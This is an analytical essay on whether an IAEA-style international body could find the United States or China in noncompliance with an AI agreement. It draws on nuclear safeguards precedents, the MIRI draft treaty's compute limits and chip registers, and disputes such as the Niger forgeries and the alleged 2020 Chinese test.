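# Could an international body find a major AI power in noncompliance?

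## What a noncompliance finding is and what AI agreements exist

A finding of noncompliance is a formal decision by an authorised international body that a state has broken an obligation it accepted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has the longest record of making such findings. Since 1991 it has handled such cases against Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. People who want international rules for advanced artificial intelligence often take the agency as their model, which raises the question of whether a similar body could make a finding against the United States or China.

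Those two countries are today's major AI powers because their territory or companies hold a large share of frontier AI development, or of the chips it needs. An AI agreement that left them out, or that could only ever find small countries in noncompliance, would leave most of the danger in place. They are also the states best able to defy an agreement, because they can ignore a finding, put pressure on the governments that voted for it, or block any penalty that would follow.

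No AI treaty has tested whether an international body could find a major AI power in noncompliance, so the evidence has to come from other areas, mainly the nuclear field. Any claim about how an AI body would behave is an inference from those cases.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

The IAEA's accounting and inspection measures are called safeguards. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, which it does by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. A noncompliance finding concerns only that agreement. The agency has no authority to rule on whether a state has kept all its promises under the NPT, as Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, stresses in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards*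 (2020), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty of 1956, lays down the sequence.

1. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who heads the staff.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states with one vote each, and most of its decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting.
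3. The Board calls on the state to remedy at once any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred". The power to make a finding rests on those words.
4. The Board reports the noncompliance to all IAEA members, to the UN Security Council and to the UN General Assembly.
5. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, in which all members sit, may also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote, if the Board recommends it.

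The secretariat, the permanent staff under the Director General, inspects, analyses and reports, but only the Board votes. The fourth step is referral of the finding to a body that can impose consequences, in practice the Security Council. The agency's own penalties are slight and would have little effect on a state that does not need its help. The agency also cannot physically stop anyone from diverting material, so UNIDIR treats the report to the Security Council as the agency's main means of enforcement.

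Before the first step, inspectors compare a state's declarations with facility records, samples, camera footage and satellite images. A mismatch counts as a discrepancy. If it involves enough material that a bomb can't be ruled out (8 kilograms of plutonium, for instance), it becomes a possible anomaly and goes to the Director General. Refusing inspectors access is also an anomaly. In every case, the state first gets a chance to explain.

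North Korea's case went through most of these stages in about a year. In 1992 inspectors found that its declaration did not fit their own evidence on plutonium separation. The agency asked for an explanation several times, got no satisfactory one, and requested a special inspection. North Korea refused. The Board declared access "essential and urgent", North Korea refused again, and on 1 April 1993 the Board found it in noncompliance. The refusal was enough for that finding, without proof that plutonium had gone into a weapon. An AI agreement could work the same way if it obliged states to admit inspectors, since a refusal is much easier to establish than a hidden training run.

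Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* notes that Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute repeatedly uses the word "shall", which in theory gives the inspectors, the Director General and the Board no choice about reporting noncompliance. The model safeguards agreement is looser. Under it, the Board "may" make the reports described in the Statute if the agency cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use, and UNIDIR concludes that the decision in practice lies with the Board. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, reviewed every case up to that year and found that none had moved directly through the steps in the Statute. He did not think better definitions would change this, because governments would argue over how to apply them in the ambiguous cases.

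### What does not count as a finding

The first Iranian case, from 2002 to 2006, includes most of the things that people confuse with a noncompliance finding. In June and August 2003 the Director General sent the Board detailed factual reports by the secretariat on nuclear activities that Iran had not declared. The drafters avoided the word "non-compliance" and wrote of a "failure to meet its obligations" instead. In September 2003 the Board expressed grave concern that Iran had still not enabled the agency to give the assurances its members needed. This vote censured Iran without ruling that it had broken its agreement. The Board made its finding on 24 September 2005, when it resolved that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constituted noncompliance under Article XII.C, but it put off the referral until February 2006.

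In 1991 the Director General put "non-compliance by Iraq" in the title of his report. From 2003, as a matter of policy, the secretariat no longer considered itself bound to use the term. Findlay welcomes the change because it leaves the verdict, and the blame for it, with the governments on the Board. The practice continues, and the Director General's June 2026 report on Iran has the neutral title *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026). For some states, the matter ended with such a report. In 2004 and 2005 the Director General told the Board that South Korea had enriched milligrams of uranium in undeclared experiments and that Egypt had repeatedly failed to report material and facilities, but the Board referred neither country to the Security Council.

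An accusation by one state has even less standing. In October 2002 the United States confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret uranium enrichment programme. The following month the Board endorsed a statement by the Director General, who voiced "deep concern" at the reports and said that such a programme *would* violate North Korea's commitments. The conditional matters because the US announcement alone did not make the claim the agency's own conclusion.

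A court judgment also differs from a noncompliance finding in that judges apply law to facts after hearing both sides, and their decision binds the states in the case. The Statute sends unsettled disputes about its meaning to the International Court of Justice. The governors on the Board, by contrast, represent governments with their own interests and alliances, and Findlay reports political controversy in every noncompliance case. A finding therefore carries weight both because the inspectors have technical credibility and because a majority of the Board's governments endorsed their conclusion. Inspectors might well produce a credible report on a major AI power that never wins that majority.

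States can also face penalties without a finding. The Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes on 3 April 1991, more than three months before the IAEA's Board ruled on Iraq's compliance.

### The findings so far

The number of IAEA cases depends on the definition. UNIDIR lists eight breaches that Directors General brought to the Board up to 2020, including breaches by Egypt and South Korea. The table leaves those two out and adds the second finding against Iran, which The Express Tribune (2026) dates to 12 June 2025.

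| State and year | The case in brief |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War exposed breaches; the Board confirmed them two days after the Director General's report. |
| Romania, 1992 | A new government disclosed small-scale reprocessing under the old regime; the Board adopted no resolution and informed the Security Council. |
| North Korea, 1993 | Refused a special inspection after its declaration conflicted with the inspectors' evidence; referred. |
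| Libya, 2004 | Disclosed more than a decade of secret work on enrichment; the Board commended its cooperation and informed the Security Council. |
| Iran, 2005 | Many breaches of its safeguards agreement; referred in February 2006. |
| Syria, 2011 | Built an undeclared reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007; referred. |
| Iran, 2025 | Second finding; referred in September 2026. |

Romania is a borderline case because the Director General told the Board orally that the country had been in noncompliance, and the Board's chair only took note. Libya's case produced a formal decision under Article XII.C. Both cases went to the Security Council "for information purposes" only, and both governments had come forward on their own. Romania had even asked for the special inspection. These cases are evidence that the procedure can close a case when the accused state wants it closed, but they provide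 very little evidence about what happens when a state resists.

The remaining findings are more instructive, and the Board's speed varied widely among them. It took two days to find against Iraq, which had just lost a war and had inspectors on its soil by order of the Security Council. The finding against Syria came three years after the Director General's first oral report. The delay between finding and referral can also be long. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, which breaks Article XII.C into numbered steps, notes that the last three can happen in sequence or all at once. The Board used this flexibility with Iran, waiting about fifteen months after the second finding before it referred the matter to the Security Council (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026).

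None of the seven entries concerns a nuclear-weapon state (the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France). These five accept safeguards only under voluntary agreements, and every case before the Board arose under a comprehensive agreement. Their absence therefore reflects how little occasion the Board has had to judge them, not failed attempts to do so. The record shows that a majority of governments will sometimes, and slowly, find against a middle-ranking or isolated state, but it offers almost no evidence about great powers.

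### What exists for AI in December 2026

As of December 2026, no binding AI agreement with international inspection appears to be in force. The two major AI powers, the United States and China, held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of a summit in Washington on 25 September, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue. The American and Chinese statements, both printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. Both include a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", another exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", President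 Trump's preferred term, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

Neither wording contains much that a state could break, apart from a promise to meet. The incident channel might eventually add more obligations. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way for either side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, and spoke of it as something the two governments were still establishing. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the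 two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. If they did, failing to report an incident above the threshold could be a breach. But with no secretariat to establish the facts and no board to vote, only the other government could declare the breach, and its declaration would be an accusation like the one Washington made against North Korea in 2002.

The November meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen produced an understanding that sounds more like a rule. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent's statement that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved. However, the understanding is in none of the written statements from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments have not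 explained how anyone would monitor it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that they have yet to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Without those definitions, even an inspector with full access to both militaries would not know what to look for. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that the dialogue session promised for November took place.

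Wider bodies exist, but they are no closer to an IAEA. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai under an agreement dated July 2026. Its membership has grown from 29 to 37 countries, mostly from the Global South but also including Russia, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. Its stated purpose is inclusive governance of AI, and it has no publicly known power to inspect members or rule on their conduct. The United States leads Pax Silica, a grouping with 26 signatories that deals with supply chains and rests on a non-binding political declaration. If either group condemned the other's leading power, that power could dismiss the finding as the work of a rival bloc.

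The UN General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against it, even though the panel assesses evidence about AI and cannot judge states. Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, while agreeing to guardrails with Xi alone. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that the United States objects less to bilateral agreements than to multilateral ones, but a bilateral agreement has no third party to make a finding of noncompliance.

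No existing arrangement can find a major AI power in noncompliance. In May 2026, OpenAI expressed support for an international body modeled on the IAEA, with China as a member. According to press accounts, American and Chinese experts called for an international inspectorate in September 2026. No treaty establishes either body. An inspectorate would also do only the secretariat's part of the work. Its inspectors could report that a state had trained a forbidden model, but nobody would have the authority to make a finding unless the founding text named a board to judge the report and gave that board a voting rule.

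## What a major AI power would have to be bound by

Even with a clear voting rule, a board could not find a state in noncompliance with an obligation the state had never accepted. The five nuclear-weapon states have accepted few obligations that the IAEA's board could find them violating, and the United States and China could negotiate similar terms for themselves in an AI agreement.

### The nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offers

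The NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards, which, according to UNIDIR, cover even material that a state controls outside its own territory. The five nuclear-weapon states have no comparable duty. They have signed voluntary-offer agreements, under which a government offers some of its civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The US agreement excludes facilities associated with activities of direct significance to national security, and the US government can remove a facility from the list whenever it chooses.

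In a country with a comprehensive agreement, failing to declare a stock of plutonium would be a breach even if nobody had built a bomb. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that the ban on diverting material to weapons must also cover undeclared material, because a state could otherwise escape the ban by declaring nothing. The United States and China have not promised to declare all their plutonium, so a hidden stock in either country would break no safeguards obligation. A nuclear-weapon state could still violate its voluntary agreement, for instance by tampering with seals at a plant the agency had chosen to inspect, but it has little reason to do so when it can lawfully make weapons material at a plant it never offered for inspection.

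The lack of findings against these five countries is therefore weak evidence that they behaved well or that the Board was lenient. If an AI agreement limited each power's duties to the data centres it chose to list, a huge training run anywhere else would not violate the agreement.

Military exemptions can be narrower than this. Under paragraph 14 of the model comprehensive agreement, a state may take nuclear material out of normal safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine propulsion, but it must first inform the agency and arrange for safeguards to resume afterwards. A government that skipped the notice would be in breach. An AI agreement could similarly keep inspectors out of military data centres but require the government to declare that they exist.

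### Treaties that bind great powers equally

The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same ban and the same duties on all its members, including the United States, Russia and China. Every member must declare its chemical weapons production facilities and open them to inspection, and members have declared 97 so far. Any member may also request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site anywhere on another member's territory. A 1998 US law requires American companies to comply, but it also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Such a refusal could be legal under US law and still breach the convention.

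Equal obligations make a finding against a great power possible, but other members may prefer not to make one. The United States and Russia both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their declared stocks. These breaches were easy to establish because the deadline was fixed and neither government hid the delay. The other members asked for extra reporting and let the destruction continue, without declaring either country in noncompliance.

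Great powers have also accepted equal numerical limits in treaties with each other. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads. Under both treaties, each government judged the other's compliance for itself. The treaties are good evidence that great powers will accept precise limits, but little evidence of whether they would let a third party rule on a breach.

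### The dispute over "noncompliance"

Even where an obligation applies, governments can disagree about whether breaking it amounts to noncompliance. The IAEA Statute uses the word without defining it. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, asked in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* how to distinguish noncompliance from "minor reporting oversights", and member states have never agreed on an answer.

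Carlson takes noncompliance to mean a material breach, which in treaty law is the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. He reasons that the Statute sends noncompliance to the Security Council, and only a very serious breach would warrant the Council's attention. Australia argued similarly on the Board in November 2004 that South Korea's undeclared experiments did not qualify, because they were small and brief, had stopped, and showed no sign of belonging to a continuing programme to make bomb material. Findlay doubts that a threat to international peace can be the test. He argues that only the Security Council can decide what threatens peace, and that small quantities are a poor guide. North Korea's failure to declare relatively small amounts of material turned out to be an early sign of a weapons programme, while South Korea's did not.

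Goldschmidt proposed a much lower threshold for noncompliance. The Board would treat any secretariat report about a particular state as a report of noncompliance unless the secretariat explicitly stated otherwise, and would refer every such case to the Security Council. He would have applied this rule retroactively to Egypt and South Korea. Findlay objects that an automatic rule would remove flexibility that has served the agency well, and that the Director General could easily avoid it by stating that a report was not one of noncompliance.

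Experts also disagree about how much the Board must establish. Under the Statute, the Board reports noncompliance that it has found, but under paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement, it may act when the agency cannot rule out diversion. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA legal adviser, argues that the safeguards agreement governs because the Statute's safeguards provisions take effect only through such agreements. Others reply that the Statute binds the Board whatever an agreement contains. In an earlier article that Findlay quotes, Carlson proposes a compromise in which the Statute covers clear cases, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, and paragraph 19 also covers inconclusive investigations. The agency's own lawyers concluded in November 2003 that the Board could act without first finding a state in noncompliance.

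Showing that it cannot verify compliance is easier for the Board than proving diversion, but Carlson thinks it would still need enough evidence to conclude that diversion was more likely than not. It would also have to investigate any reasonable explanation from the state. I expect wording like paragraph 19 would be very useful in an AI agreement, because it could support a finding against a government that stalled inspectors without refusing them outright. The United States and China might refuse to sign for the same reason.

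Intent has mattered in practice, although neither text makes it a condition. Peter Jenkins, a former British governor on the Board, reviewed the cases in which the Board found noncompliance that needed reporting to the Security Council. In each case, inspectors had evidence of concealment and of either deliberate failure to declare material or diversion of it. They also had at least grounds to suspect that the state aimed to gain the capacity to build weapons. Findlay points out that an accused state could contest each of these terms. A great power would have the lawyers and intelligence agencies to do so effectively.

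### Which AI rules would support a clear finding

An AI agreement can avoid some of these arguments by basing findings on things inspectors can count. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to prevent the premature creation of AI much smarter than humans, has published a full treaty text that does this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that the political will for it does not yet exist and call their numbers best guesses.

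Their draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10^23. Governments must report any run above 10^22 in advance, and the run can start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 existing models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, so both powers would be promising to stop training that their companies already do.

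The draft also requires each state to keep every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip for AI, in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, the state must submit a register of these clusters with the location, type and quantity of the chips, and must update it at least every 90 days. On fairly optimistic assumptions, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. At the same rate per chip, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level in about 12 days.

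| Obligation in the MIRI draft | What a finding would need | What the accused state could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | A cluster that is missing from the register | Whether separate groups of chips form one cluster |
| Report training above 10^22 FLOP in advance | A run above the limit and no report | The size of the run |
| Ban training above 10^24 FLOP | A run above the limit and no special authorisation | The size of the run, and whether the government permitted it |
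| Admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours | An approved inspection and a refusal | Very little |
| Ban prohibited research | A judgement about where the research leads | Nearly everything |

Refusing an approved inspection would be the clearest breach, but the draft's council would first have to approve the inspection, and the United States and China both sit on the council. The duty to declare chips is therefore the most promising basis for a finding against either country. Inspectors would have to find an undeclared cluster, count its chips and check them against the register. Findlay notes that the IAEA Board's 2011 finding similarly cited Syria's failure to declare a reactor, and that the Board did not have to show that any nuclear material had gone to weapons.

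The training limit is almost as precise on paper, but a finding would depend on an estimate of the run's compute, which the accused state could challenge. Scher and colleagues anticipate one argument, about low-precision arithmetic, by using whichever of two counting methods gives the higher total. A state could still dispute how to count several runs on the same model, because the limits apply to each run and the draft does not explain how to add them up. It might also claim that its run was legal on the day it began, because the head of the technical staff can change a threshold with immediate effect for 30 days in an emergency.

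A ban on "dangerous capabilities" would be closer to what people worry about. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A finding of noncompliance would turn into a dispute among experts over test results. The draft's research rules have the same weakness. They restrict work that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A technical division would classify research as controlled or prohibited. This would help in clear cases, but a government could contest the classification of any borderline project.

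A fixed compute limit can become too lax over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a developer would need less than 4 × 10^22 FLOP for what once took 10^24. A state could then build the systems the limit was meant to prevent while staying under it, and no board could find it in breach. The draft restricts research partly to slow this trend. The IAEA has a milder version of the problem. It set the quantities of nuclear material that count as significant in the late 1970s and has never changed them, although some observers think they are too high.

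The draft differs most from the voluntary offers in having no blanket exemption for military and intelligence data centres. A sensitive site would get more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors, but a cluster above the limit would still have to appear in the register. A secret military cluster of that size in Nevada or Inner Mongolia would therefore be a breach, whatever it was computing. It would be harder to find that a government had wrongly denied access, because the draft leaves the monitoring rules for each type of site to its technical body. A government that turned inspectors away could claim that its site was entitled to special treatment. Scher and colleagues concede that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if members thought the rules unfair.

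### When a company's training run is the state's breach

Companies do most frontier AI training, and international law does not automatically treat a company's conduct as its government's. The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as an army laboratory, for that of private parties acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for private conduct it later adopts as its own. Owning shares in a company or giving it a licence does not by itself make the state responsible for what the company does.

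A treaty can hold a state responsible without proof that a company acted on its behalf, by giving the state its own duty to prevent the company's conduct. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, a government promises not to conduct a banned run and to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one. The breach is then the government's own act or failure to act. However, the article does not settle who is responsible when an American company uses a data centre abroad, so the host country and the United States could each blame the other.

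The easiest case is a training run that the state itself ordered. If a defence ministry told a company to secretly train a model above 10^24 FLOP, the company would be acting on the state's instructions, and the run would count as the state's own. Inspectors wouldn't need to find the order. Evidence that the government knew about the run and let it continue would be enough, because the government would then have permitted it. The government also couldn't excuse the run by claiming harmless intentions, because Article II presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

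A run that the government failed to notice is a much harder case, because in ordinary language nobody permits what they don't know about. Article I of the draft goes further and requires each state to prevent work towards superintelligence, but a duty to prevent can mean a duty to succeed or only a duty to try. In Bosnia's case against Serbia in 2007, the International Court of Justice treated the duty to prevent genocide as a duty to try. It held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it, and does not break the duty merely because genocide occurs. If Article I is read the same way, a government with a working system of licences and inspections could miss a secret run without being in breach.

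A state's claim of ignorance has to be believable, though. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the same court refused to assume that Albania knew about a minefield just because it lay in Albanian waters. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have noticed anyone laying mines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, so either major AI power would struggle to claim that it had missed a larger one at home. They are unsure whether anyone could reliably find clusters of 1,000, so a state could more plausibly claim to have missed one of those.

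The duty to declare chips would help again in this case. Under Article V, each state "ensures" that its large clusters are in declared facilities, which reads as a promise of a result. A board could find that a government had broken this promise without deciding what the government knew about the training. But the draft asks only for reasonable efforts to detect people who assemble a cluster from loose chips. And if the run took place in a declared data centre, the government could answer that the international inspectors had missed it too.

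The last case is a run that the government discovered and reported. The draft requires the government to halt the run and inform the technical body, which must approve any restart. If the duty to prevent is only a duty to try, a government that did this promptly has probably met it. If it is a duty to succeed, the government breached it as soon as the run passed the limit, and reporting the run can only soften the response. IAEA practice does not settle the question, since Libya was found in noncompliance despite disclosing voluntarily, while South Korea and Egypt avoided such a finding after cooperating.

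I think the agreement should protect a government that quickly reports a company's violation, because otherwise the government would have a strong reason to keep quiet. If late reports were protected too, a government could let the company finish the model before reporting it. The draft gives a state only 36 hours to acknowledge another member's concern and five days to clarify the matter, but it sets no deadline for reporting a violation the state discovers itself. A similar deadline for reporting would make delay itself a breach, but inspectors would need evidence of when the government found out.

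## When a secretariat's report on a great power is believed

A board of governments votes on what its secretariat reports and seldom has evidence of its own. An accused state with no good answer to the charge can therefore attack the report. The United States and China could do this better than any country the IAEA's Board has found in noncompliance. Both have their own satellites, laboratories and technical experts. Many governments also depend on one or the other for trade or protection, and would welcome a reason to doubt the inspectors.

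### Where credibility comes from

A secretariat is most convincing when its staff have been inside the site and taken their own measurements. North Korea admitted to separating plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. Without free access, investigators have to gather evidence from outside, as the UN human rights office did for its 2022 report on Xinjiang.

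Whether a report is believed also depends on how the secretariat handles its measurements. The IAEA sends swabs from inspected sites to laboratories in several countries without telling them where the swabs came from. For an important sample, it can compare results from more than one laboratory. If the results agree, a government that disputes them has to explain how independent laboratories made the same mistake.

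The accused state may also claim that the head of the secretariat serves someone else. The IAEA's Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval, so a Director General who wants another term has to keep most governments content. The United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, who had contradicted it over Iraq, but it found little support and the Board reappointed him in 2005. In 2002, the United States had gathered enough votes to remove the head of the chemical-weapons body.

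The MIRI draft treaty would expose its Director-General to more direct pressure. The United States and China both sit on the council that appoints and can recall the Director-General. A Director-General preparing a report on either country would know that the country had a say in whether they kept the job. Limiting the head to one long term, with removal only for misconduct, would weaken that pressure, but it would also make a biased Director-General harder to remove.

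Funding raises a similar suspicion. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. Under the UN's scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and China owes 20 per cent. An AI body that used the same scale would get more than two-fifths of its income from the two states it mainly existed to watch. Large contributions don't guarantee obedience, though. In 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that evidence from the United States, its largest contributor, was false.

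### The Niger documents

In January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. The IAEA, whose inspectors had returned to Iraq two months earlier, asked Washington for its evidence. The agency had no way of testing the claim until February, when the United States handed over documents it had received from a foreign government. They suggested that Niger had planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium.

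VOA reported at the time that IAEA staff obtained genuine correspondence from Niger's government and compared its format, contents and signatures with those of the disputed documents. They also discussed the charges with Iraq and Niger. The forgeries were poor. Sources told CNN (2003) that one letter had a "childlike" signature that was clearly not that of Niger's president, and that another was dated October 2000 and signed by a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were "in fact not authentic" and that "these specific allegations are unfounded" (Dawn, *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*).

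American intelligence accepted this almost at once. In the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a memo dated 11 March, analysts wrote that they did not dispute ElBaradei's conclusion and that the United States had expressed doubts about the documents when it supplied them. But the government kept the memo secret until 2019. On 16 March, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong about Iraq's nuclear programme and that the IAEA had a record of underestimating Iraq or missing what it was doing.

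Late that night, the US government advised ElBaradei to pull his inspectors out of Baghdad, according to his published statement to the Board the next day. The invasion began on 20 March. ElBaradei's report had changed what specialists believed about one piece of evidence, but it had not changed what the US government did. It affected the public argument later, when the White House conceded in July that the claim about African uranium should not have been in Bush's speech. Britain never withdrew its version of the claim, which it said rested on other intelligence, and an official British review in 2004 judged it well founded.

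After the invasion, ElBaradei asked the Security Council to let the agency resume its work in Iraq, arguing that only the agency had the legal power to verify the country's nuclear activities (UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*). The United States instead relied mainly on its own search teams. In 2004, those teams reported finding no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991.

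This was a fairly easy test of a secretariat's independence. The forgeries contained mistakes that anyone with a list of Niger's ministers could confirm, and the country that supplied them already had doubts. ElBaradei was also clearing Iraq of one charge, so nobody had to vote against the United States. The CIA's response is still significant because the CIA had no reason to be generous to ElBaradei. It accepted the result because people could find the evidence convincing without trusting the IAEA's judgement about Iraq.

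### The alleged Chinese test

In 2026 a secretariat had much weaker evidence when it had to respond to an accusation against a great power. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Its organisation, the CTBTO, runs a network of more than 300 stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive material. The treaty isn't in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it haven't done so, including the United States and China, which have both signed it.

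On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

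Floyd (2026) answered the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*. He wrote that the network had detected no event on that date "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later analysis had not changed this. He added that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb.

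China cited only the first half of this answer. On 11 February its ambassador in Vienna said that Floyd's statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). The statement didn't demonstrate that, because the network could have missed a test below 500 tonnes.

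The United States gave more detail on 17 February, when Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 at the Lop Nur test site, about 720 kilometres away. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything else and ruled out a mining blast and an earthquake. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegation an attempt "to fabricate excuses for resuming" American nuclear tests. Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

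That day the CTBTO (2026) published a second statement by Floyd. It said the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC, the time the Americans had given. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and nobody could confidently assess their cause "with this data alone". The coordinates in the statement are about 60 kilometres apart, which suggests that signals this weak are hard to locate precisely.

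On 6 February Floyd said that the network had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test, and on 17 February he said that it had detected something it could not identify. The two statements are consistent, but a casual reader could easily think that he had changed his mind. If he had mentioned the two small events in the first statement, China's ambassador would have found it harder to present that statement as an acquittal. An AI secretariat could avoid this problem by publishing its raw observations together with the smallest breach it could have detected.

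The United States attributed the weak signal to decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which estimated that decoupling in rock would reduce a test's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. China's earlier tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, so a 300-tonne explosion there might look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes. But the technique is difficult, because the testers can't be sure in advance how well it will work.

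Outside experts who examined the same event mostly reached the same uncertain answer. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region with a pattern that could fit an explosion. It warned that natural earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in the satellite images either.

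Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, applied a more sensitive method to the network's own data, comparing the recordings with the signals of known earlier events. He found 30 possible small events in the wider region over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Their timing suggested that mining and other industry caused most of them, and he identified none as a nuclear test. His results can't settle what caused the disputed signal, but he could do this work only because the organisation's data was available beyond its own staff.

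Governments could still draw different conclusions from the same uncertainty. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published by the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), accepts that the seismic evidence is inconclusive but advises Germany to take the possibility of a violation seriously, partly because Beijing has offered no convincing explanation. China could reply that it shouldn't have to explain a signal that nobody can identify. A board would have faced the same disagreement about who had the burden of proof.

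Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that the sensors were never meant to stand alone. Under the treaty, disputes below their limit were supposed to go to consultations and on-site inspections, which require the treaty to be in force. The accuser and the accused were therefore both helping to prevent the inspections that might have resolved their dispute. In April, Floyd said his organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, Rudaw reported. On 30 September, the United States set off a chemical explosion meant to improve detection of low-yield nuclear blasts (The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026)).

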